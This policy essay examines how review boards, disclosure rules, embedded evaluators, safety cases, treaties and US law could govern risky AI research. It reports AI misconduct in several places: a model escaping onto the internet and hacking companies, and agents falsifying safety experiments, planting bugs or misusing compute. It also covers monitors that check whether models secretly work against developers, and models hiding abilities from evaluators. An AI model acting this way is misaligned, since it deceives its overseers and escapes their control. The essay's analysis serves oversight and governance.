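The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. US enforcement agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but says it does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the timing of releases. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court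 could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of output, and says existing legal protection for joint research is only partial.

This weakens one of the best arguments for a shared review board. In the earlier worked example, a delay was not worthwhile against a close rival until that rival agreed to wait too. The Forum's members can probably warn one another about an attack without much legal risk. An agreement to hold back their papers for six months is legally less certain, particularly if each paper describes a method the company is about to sell.

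Many officials see no need for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

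These critics have a point about motives, but companies still lack clear rules. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes how the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and took comments on a replacement until May 2026, but did not then issue one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked its contributors whether existing law was enough. A review board could use an existing procedure to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement. The board could also advise each company separately and let that company make the final decision. Separate advice would be safer legally, but a company asked to wait would not know whether its rivals were waiting too.

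### Conflicts of interest and non-members

Shared safety rules can also be used against competitors. AI Central notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a rival's model can pass it. Restricted access raises a similar problem. A legal analysis in April argued that Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos Preview might violate the Sherman Act because only members of the group could use the model.

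The leading companies also invest in one another. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. If a shared board had to decide whether OpenAI should delay a profitable result, Microsoft's representative and those of any direct competitors would have a financial interest in the decision. A board made up only of company employees might have nobody left to vote once everyone with a conflict had withdrawn.

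The Partnership has a broader membership but the same problem. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. In 2021, the Partnership itself acknowledged concerns about corporate influence on research. It suggested that authors disclose their funding in more detail and report any changes their employer made to a paper, though it did not know how anyone would enforce this. An expert pool would be more credible if its members had no financial ties to the companies they advised and if the companies could not choose them.

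Membership is voluntary, so people who dislike the rules can stay out or leave. In 2019, Duettmann and colleagues noted that the search company Baidu had become the Partnership's first Chinese member, but Baidu left in 2020. No Chinese developer belongs to the White House accord. Neither the accord nor the Forum would have stopped two master's students from publishing their copy of GPT-2.

A membership body can influence non-members only if other organizations adopt its rules. For example, a conference could require the Partnership's proposed certificate for certain papers, or a large customer could refuse to buy models from companies without an external audit. That would put pressure on developers who had never joined, but it would also give existing members a reason to make the certificate expensive, so the body would need to offer cheap or free review to small laboratories.

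## What changes when the research bears on AGI?

Reviewers of papers on attacks or surveillance usually have a particular harm in mind, such as a stolen document or a wrongful arrest. In AGI-relevant research, there is often no such specific harm to look for. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train a language model of a given quality with one-fifth of the usual computing power. Its paper describes no attack and uses no personal data, so most conference reviewers would have no reason to flag it. Yet if the method works on the largest models, it could do far more to bring AGI closer than a paper on face recognition would.

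### An attack paper and a training method

A board experienced in adversarial research would start with the questions it already knows. The table compares the answers for the training method with the answers for an attack that makes a chatbot reveal confidential documents.

| Question | Attack on a chatbot | More efficient training method |
|---|---|---|
| Who would misuse it, and how? | Thieves, to obtain documents | Nobody in particular, though anyone who trains models could train a stronger one |
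| Who should hear about it first? | The chatbot's developer | Unclear, because no product has a flaw |
| How long should publication wait? | Until a fix is ready, or an agreed deadline | No event marks the end of the danger |
| Can the authors leave out the dangerous part? | Often, by omitting the working example | Hardly, because the main idea is the dangerous part |
| How soon will others find it? | The board can estimate this | The board can estimate this, with more difficulty |
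| Can the board act before the harm? | Usually | Perhaps not, because the laboratory may already be using the method |

Only the question about rivals still works, and the board must ask it carefully, because asking another laboratory whether it is close to a fivefold saving reveals that such a saving is possible.

The benefits and dangers come from the same idea. With cheaper training, a university could build its own model for medical research, and each model would take less electricity to train. But a company with a fixed budget could also train a far more capable model. In the case of the voice system, the laboratory could publish the theory and withhold the trained model, but here an expert might need only a paragraph of theory to reproduce the method.

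Shevlane and Dafoe designed their comparison of attackers and defenders for deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they suggested extending it to accidents, where the remedy may be to repair the technology itself. For example, researchers could delay releasing a text generator until it stopped producing obscenities. The training method has no comparable defect, but people may be unable to control the systems they build with it. Solving that problem could take much longer than any embargo.

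Invented budgets can illustrate who gains from publication. A leading laboratory can spend 1,000 units on training, its nearest rival 400 and a start-up 100. The table shows what each laboratory's best model would have cost to train with the old method.

| | Leader | Rival | Start-up | Leader's advantage over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the method | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 2.5 times |
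| The leader uses it secretly | 5,000 | 400 | 100 | 12.5 times |
| The leader publishes it and everyone uses it | 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 2.5 times |

If the leader publishes, the start-up can train a better model than the rival could before publication. Secrecy prevents this but multiplies the leader's advantage by five. Neither choice affects the most capable model, which the leader trains either way.

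Reviewers could accept every figure in this table and still disagree about whether publication does harm. A reviewer who fears a race among many developers would count the start-up's progress as a harm, while one who fears a single dominant company would count it as a benefit. The formula for valuing a delay doesn't help much here, because these reviewers disagree about whether the harm per month is positive or negative.

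If the leader's model is dangerous, the harm can begin inside the laboratory before the board finishes reviewing the manuscript. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen once AI agents do most of a laboratory's research. Agents with unintended goals could falsify safety experiments, plant bugs in code or use the laboratory's computers for unapproved projects. Much of this is speculative, but the attack on Hugging Face also came from agents that were not part of a released product.

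The commercial stakes are also much higher. A company that delays a paper about someone else's chatbot loses little except some publicity. The new method would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to $200 million, so a company that agreed not to use it would give up $800 million in savings on a single run. A board that can only advise would struggle to get that agreement.

### Rules that fit only today's technology

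Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against "overfitting to the present-day technologies" when they design publication norms. A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Similarly, a review board that has assessed hundreds of attack papers might come to assume that research with no identifiable victim carries no risk, and approve a training method within minutes.

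Shevlane and Dafoe recommended judging a paper by the family of methods likely to grow out of it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, for example, some critics replied that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but other researchers soon began to remove that limitation. This advice works well for text generators, but it is too broad for fundamental research, because almost any improvement in training belongs to a family that might one day include AGI. A board needs some way to identify the few results that matter among thousands, and the size of the improvement is probably the best place to start.

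In 2023, Wasil and colleagues designed a review process for this kind of work. Each laboratory would have a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from its safety, governance and security teams. Before an important publication, researchers would complete a questionnaire on how the result might affect competition between developers, as well as who might misuse it. The board would then recommend full publication, partial publication or none. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review at the rate laboratories were then publishing.

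That workload is manageable, but Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that the board's members, being employees, might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their managers wanted to publish. They suggested that an outside organisation might eventually run the board, which would reduce this fear but require companies to show outsiders their most valuable ideas.

Their proposal for delayed release fits the training method better than coordinated disclosure does. The researchers would put a dated, encrypted copy of the paper in a private repository, with a statement explaining why they were withholding it. They would publish when another team announced a similar result, or could choose to publish after a set time. The physicist Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram to establish that he had found it first.

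No vendor has to fix anything under this arrangement, and the authors keep some of the credit. Wasil and colleagues also argued that secrecy is easier to reverse than publication, since a laboratory can always release a paper later. But releasing it later doesn't recover the research that others would have done in the meantime. The repository also doesn't stop the laboratory from using its own method.

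### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Developers were discussing this kind of restraint well before 2023. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, went further. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of MIRI's new results would stay private unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI worried that work meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful. Because MIRI had no product to protect, this safety rationale is more convincing than a company's would be. But when MIRI announced in December 2020 that this research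 had largely failed, outsiders had seen too little of it to have helped or to learn much from the failure.

By 2023 the leading companies were also talking about publishing less. Wasil and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. They also quote Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, as suggesting that the industry's open culture might have to end. In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety in its technical report.

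Google DeepMind's motives for restricting publication two years later seem mainly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former researchers linked the changes to competition. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the new process saved researchers from working on papers that would never get approval, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

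A company's stated reason for keeping a training method secret proves little, because safety and profit both favour secrecy. But a company worried about profit would use the method at once, while one worried about safety would first ask whether it could control the stronger model that resulted, and would be willing to show the method to an independent reviewer. A board can use these differences to test what a company says about its motives. Anthropic's 2023 policy passes only part of this test, because the company kept its methods from others but went on building stronger models itself.

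OpenAI has been much more open about what its models discover than about how it trains them. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI cautioned that the other results could contain errors. Mathematicians can use the theorems without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, and rivals learn little from them about how to build one.

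Publishing the discoveries and withholding the method preserves a good deal of scientific value. But it gives outsiders almost no information about whether the model is safe, and some discoveries are themselves risky, such as those that affect cryptographic security.

### From asking for secrecy to asking for disclosure

Research on attacks and surveillance is normally published, and reviewers sometimes ask for restraint. At the leading AI companies, the most important research is already secret, so people worried about safety now often ask for more disclosure. The two requests are consistent because a company can withhold the details of a training method, which a rival could use to build a more powerful model, and still tell a regulator that it is using the method. The regulator can then ask what precautions the company has taken. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in 2020 that openness lets outsiders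 hold laboratories to account for their projects. A norm that only restricted publication would remove this check.

IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) set out in 2026 what outsiders would need to know about the automation of AI research. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to slow it deliberately if necessary. IFP's proposals cover five kinds of information:

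| Information | Legal duty to publish it | What IFP recommends |
|---|---|---|
| General progress in AI, such as how results improve with more computing power | Minimal | Voluntary publication |
| How well AI performs research tasks, such as generating hypotheses | Minimal | Voluntary publication |
| How far each company has automated its own research, including how often people check the work | Minimal | Voluntary publication |
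| Risk management and incidents | Partial, under state laws such as California's SB 53 | Federal law |
| The rules of behaviour that companies train their models to follow | None in federal law | Federal law |

Outsiders want more evidence because what exists is limited and sometimes conflicting. In one safety project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Anthropic published that comparison itself, and two people are a very small sample. Anthropic's tests also suggest that AI progress has sped up with its recent Mythos models, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its own data. Figures from every company, collected in the same way, would help settle the disagreement.

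The case for disclosing incidents is even clearer. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to report that a model had escaped onto the internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If a company reported incidents as they happened, fewer would first come to light in a lawsuit.

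IFP doesn't want companies to publish new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, though it thinks every leading developer is probably already familiar with general technical measures. The laboratory in the example could therefore report that its training had become five times as efficient without explaining how. Even that number would encourage rivals to look for the method, so there is a case for giving the number to the government first. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.

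OpenAI took a small step in this direction in November, when it published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

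Outsiders can check such claims only if they can see the evidence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and hoped to become one of these evaluators, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because nobody can find a failure that occurs during training by examining only the finished model.

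The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

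On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities and risks | Harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
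| Transluce, a research laboratory | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Training runs, to find and correct problems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

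OpenAI's agreement with Apollo shows how a company can protect its secrets without fully controlling the findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish a claim from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so. Readers should therefore learn when evidence is missing, even if they can't see it.

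Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but stressed that they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was more critical, pointing out that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of a team and choose which employees the team may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes are still a weakness. Outside researchers also need enough time. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

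Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way. An agreement that gives evaluators access to staff should also protect the staff who speak to them.

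### Safety cases for training

A safety case requires the developer to show that things will go acceptably well, whereas a conference reviewer asks authors what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to development, including training, which matters for a risk that can arise before release.

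Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. To conclude that a model is not secretly working against its developers, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

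Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can attack any of them. If a laboratory adopted the new training method, it would have to check whether evidence from earlier models still applied to a much more capable one. Review would no longer depend on identifying a specific misuse, because reviewers would be asking whether the laboratory could control the model it was about to train.

OpenAI published its first guidelines for making model training safer on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as removing training tasks that reward cheating, keeping records that agents can't alter and pausing a run automatically when monitors detect danger. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation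 or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. Unlike publication norms, these rules apply where the danger arises. During the same period, OpenAI has also made the costly decisions to pause training and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought full use of the September guidelines would greatly improve on existing practice but might still not be enough.

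OpenAI writes the safety case, and its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board review the decision. In industries with strong regulators, a company can't approve its own safety case. The evaluators could challenge OpenAI's evidence, but nothing in the published terms lets them stop a training run.

A rule for when a safety case is necessary must also stay effective as training methods improve. If the rule applied only to runs above 1,000 units of computing power, the laboratory could use the new method to train an equally capable model with 200 units and avoid review. OpenAI has since proposed setting limits by perplexity and other tests, and requiring proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross one. Perplexity would reflect the improvement even if the model was trained with little computing power. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist,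 Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Should some of this research stop?

MIRI now argues that review inside companies is far too weak. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI much more capable than people would probably escape human control, with human extinction the likely result. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would eventually use it to halt that development worldwide, possibly for decades, until researchers could justify confidence that continuing was safe.

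People who doubt the prediction can still see value in the Off Switch, because preparing it lets governments decide later whether to stop. If they wait for proof before preparing, they may have no means of stopping. Secrecy at one company is no substitute, since its competitors would carry on.

MIRI followed this in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training and track AI chips to verify compliance. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

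The example shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Suppose the treaty capped training at 100 units. With the new method, a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would previously have needed 500 units. Governments would have to lower the cap to 20 to keep the same protection, and a second discovery of the same size would require a cap of 4. Each reduction would also restrict more ordinary work.

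A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but a researcher can work out a training method on a whiteboard and test it on a small model. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and recommends developing better verification technology first. A ban in one country would be easier to enforce but could put that country's companies behind foreign ones. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist.

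Restrictions could also hold back research that would make AI safer. Researchers often have to train or modify large models to study how they fail, and the new method would let universities do this more cheaply. A halt would succeed only if safety research continued, so the treaty would need exemptions, and officials would have to decide which projects qualified. MIRI's experience after 2018 suggests that this would be hard, since MIRI feared that even its safety work might speed up AI.

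The last major objection is that restrictions concentrate power. Clymer and colleagues recognise that the spread of AI can strengthen defences and keep a few organisations from becoming too powerful, but they favour caution once AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. In the earlier table, secrecy gave the leader a 12.5-fold advantage. A universal ban would avoid this, but it would give the governments enforcing it great power over research. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian control as medium under a halt and high under a US government project to build advanced AI first, which is one reason they oppose the project.

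Less drastic proposals would restrict only the automation of AI research. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. On fully autonomous self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed would not automatically require licences or approval before release.

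IFP suggests agreeing on danger thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from automated research to safety work or to applications of existing models. This would sacrifice fewer benefits than a halt, and people who expect little danger could accept the plan because they would not expect any company to cross a threshold. The plan depends on companies disclosing enough for others to know when they have crossed one.

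The choice between IFP's plan and MIRI's depends largely on whether warning signs will come before serious danger. OpenAI's agents caused visible damage in July while people could still stop them, and if later failures follow that pattern, thresholds may work. But a model that could hide its abilities from its evaluators might cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Anyone who thinks this is likely has good reason to want the means of stopping set up beforehand.

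## In what order could a review body's powers be added?

The four-stage design below combines published proposals. No board has tested it as a whole, and its numerical thresholds are illustrative.

The design takes its questionnaire, review board and private repository from Wasil and colleagues. They proposed these for individual laboratories and let each one decide whether its board could give orders or only advice. They also admitted that all three policies were "gameable" and depended partly on the laboratory's commitment to safety. The design therefore uses a single board outside the laboratories from the start, which they suggested only as a later possibility.

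| Stage | Research covered | Board's power | Members | Trigger for the next stage | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | Any AI project whose authors ask | Offers shared questions and advice, which authors may ignore | Researchers in security, privacy and machine learning, with people from affected groups | Of the cases that either of two panels would restrict, both would restrict at least two-thirds | Few authors return, or the panels still disagree after two years |
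| **Required review** | Working attacks on products in use; new datasets and re-identification models made from images of identifiable people | Requires changes, or delays publication for up to 90 days, renewable once while a vendor builds a fix | Adds paid staff, lawyers and a separate appeal panel | Ten cases in which delay is not enough, and a successful outside test of the board's own security | The appeal panel overturns more than a third of restrictions |
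| **Restricted sharing** | Tools, data and models that remain dangerous after a delay | Decides who may use them, and warns affected laboratories in confidence | Adds security specialists; company employees may advise but not vote | AI agents complete half of a fixed set of week-long research tasks, whatever stage the board has reached | A serious leak, or repeated refusals that the board cannot justify on appeal |
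| **Project review** | Projects that aim to halve the computing power needed for a given model quality, or to automate most of a research team's work | Sets conditions before the project starts, or refuses it | A majority of publicly appointed members, with safety researchers and independent evaluators | None, though a regulator could take over | Expires after three years unless outside reviewers renew it |

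The trigger for required review excludes cases that neither panel would restrict. Most papers are harmless, so two panels can have high overall agreement and still disagree about the papers that matter. The two NeurIPS committees compared in 2021 agreed on about 96% of papers, even though they rarely flagged the same ones.

Project review has to cover work with no obvious victim, so it is harder to define which projects need it. A question from Wasil and colleagues could help: if another group had released the same work first, would that make it easier to build AGI or put pressure on the laboratory to move faster? A laboratory that answers yes should send the project to the board. Researchers can't always predict a breakthrough, so they would also have to report one that emerged from a project that didn't require review.

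### One project through the four stages

Suppose a university team, with money from a large AI company, plans an agent that discovers ways to make chatbots reveal confidential documents.

At the advice stage, the team answers the shared questions before it starts. For one of them, it must suppose that the release has caused a catastrophe and explain what might have happened. The team imagines thieves using the agent against hospitals. The board suggests testing the agent only on private copies of the chatbots and finding a contact at each developer in advance. The team uses private copies but forgets to find the contacts.

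A year later, the agent has found working attacks on four products in use, so the paper must go through review. The conference will not accept it without the board's decision. The board orders a 90-day delay, and the team appeals because three of the four developers have already fixed the flaw. The appeal panel shortens the delay to 45 days, provided the team leaves out the attack on the fourth product.

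The paper is now public, but the agent can still find new attacks, and no single patch will prevent that. Under restricted sharing, the board lets security testers at the affected companies use the agent. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, each person has an independent 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. The chance of a leak is then about 39% with 100 people and 92% with 500. (They give 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that nobody leaks.) The board would therefore do better to run the agent on its own servers than to send out copies.

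The company then wants the agent to help train its next model. The agent would find the model's weaknesses, write new training tasks and start another round without waiting for a researcher. The company may never publish this work, so a publication rule would not cover it. With project review, the board could examine the plan before training begins. It could require that a person approve each round, that outside evaluators receive the results, and that training stop at a set test score. If the company could not show that it would notice a loss of control, the board could refuse the project.

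### What experts supported in 2023

Some evidence, though old, suggests that experts support parts of this design. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build AGI should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it.

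The survey also covered practices relevant to later stages. Its scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement:

| Practice | Average score | Relevant part of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review before publication | 1.7 | Advice and required review |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 1.5 | Restricted sharing |
| Letting other laboratories' researchers examine powerful models before deployment | 0.7 | Restricted sharing |
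| Telling other laboratories before deploying powerful models | 0.4 | Restricted sharing |
| Risk assessment before training | 1.6 | Project review |
| Registering large training runs with a government body | 1.1 | Project review |
| More outside scrutiny as models become more capable | 1.6 | Capability trigger |

The experts supported assessing risks before training more than opening models to rivals. Restricted sharing may therefore meet more resistance than project review, even though it comes earlier in the design. An independent board could help by passing on a warning without showing one company another's model.

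The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had selected people with experience in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged a probable bias towards experts they knew. They also suspected that more people agreed because the statements did not specify how or when laboratories should act. Someone who supports internal review may oppose an outside board that can refuse a project. Respondents from the laboratories were more favourable on average than those from universities or civil society, but there were only 25 of them, and they did not necessarily speak for their employers.

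### What could make a decision binding

People can ignore the board unless someone with power over them acts on its decisions. Five levers are available:

| Lever | Whom it can bind | Where it is most useful | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference acceptance | Authors who want to present there | Required review | Authors can publish elsewhere |
| Research funding | Universities and other grant holders | Required review and project review | Companies can pay for their own research |
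| Access to computing | Teams that rent chips or use a public supercomputer | Project review | Large companies own data centres |
| Contracts | Laboratories that sign | Restricted sharing and project review | Others can decline to sign |
| Law | Everyone within a country | Project review | Free-speech rights and foreign laboratories |

Conferences can act fastest because they already decide which papers to accept. If several conferences adopted the same review board, an author could not avoid its decision by submitting to another of those conferences. But a conference has no power over a company that keeps its results secret.

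Funders can intervene before the work begins, and their conditions can have legal force. An older edition of the US export rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2011), gives the example of a researcher whose Department of Energy grant requires clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not break the export rules, but the researcher could face administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws.

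A cloud provider could similarly ask for the board's approval before it rents out enough chips for a large training run. This would reach companies that need no grant, but they could split the run between several providers. More efficient training methods would also weaken the limit.

A laboratory could sign a contract to obey the board and put up money that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Investors or large customers could insist on this. The contract should require long notice before withdrawal, perhaps a year, since a company could otherwise leave as soon as the board refused a valuable project. A contract shared by several companies would raise the same competition-law problems that companies already face when they want to coordinate delays.

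### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private conference can generally refuse a paper without violating it. A law requiring a board's permission before publication would be much harder to defend in court.

The best-known example is *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export either, and its rules counted posting on the internet as an export. The department later conceded that the paper was exempt. A panel of judges ruled two to one that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it takes place.

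The panel treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that code loses its protection as expression because it can also control a computer.

The judges found serious faults in the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they considered an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. Applicants who were refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court.

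A government board reviewing publications would therefore need precise criteria, a short and fixed time limit, and prompt review by a judge. It might also have to go to court itself and prove that the restriction was justified. The panel mentioned this requirement but did not decide whether it applied in every case. The 90-day delay in the table might not be lawful, since the judges never considered whether 90 days alone was short enough.

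The government can block a paper on national security grounds only by proving that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard the panel took from the Pentagon Papers case. A paper with instructions for an imminent attack might meet that standard, but one describing a more efficient training method probably would not, because the harm would depend on what other people later built with it. Prior restraint is therefore hardest to justify for the research that most worries people concerned about AGI.

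Lawmakers would face less legal risk if they regulated the training and use of dangerous models instead of papers about them. The panel contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, which apply to an activity in general and carry little danger of censorship. A permit for large training runs is more like a building permit than a licence to publish is. A laboratory could still argue that the permit suppressed its research, so the law should set out technical grounds for refusal and allow appeals to a court.

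*Bernstein* is only persuasive authority. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999), but the rehearing never happened. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government first loosened the rules, and a district judge then ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls an earlier ruling in his favour, from 1997, the leading case on encryption and free speech, but that ruling came from a district court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

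The panel also expressed no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A trained model consists largely of numbers that people can't read as an explanation, so a court might protect a paper about the model more strongly than the model itself.

### Export controls and binding review

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules for dual-use technology, don't cover most published research. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in a version current to August 2026, unclassified technology and software are exempt once anyone can obtain and share them without restriction. Sending a manuscript to a journal also counts as publishing if the author intends the work to become public. The exceptions are certain encryption software and computer files ready for use in making guns. Officials therefore can't use these rules to restrict AI papers in general.

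A second exclusion creates a problem for review boards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* covers results that researchers intend and are free to publish. Researchers who accept publication restrictions generally lose this exclusion until the restrictions end. The rule permits some reviews, including brief checks for patents, a sponsor's check for its own confidential information, and voluntary review by the US government if the researchers follow the outcome. The rule has no exception for review by an independent safety board.

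A university team that promised to obey such a board might therefore bring its unpublished work under export control. Whether it needed a licence would depend on the technology and who receives it, but even showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export. LBNL, a US national laboratory in California, tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have not agreed to let sponsors or the government approve publication. University lawyers may well advise against joining the scheme for this reason.

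Purely voluntary advice doesn't affect the exclusion, because authors remain free to publish. A short, fixed delay suspends the exclusion only until the restriction expires. For anything stronger, the board should ask the Bureau for an exception before universities sign up.

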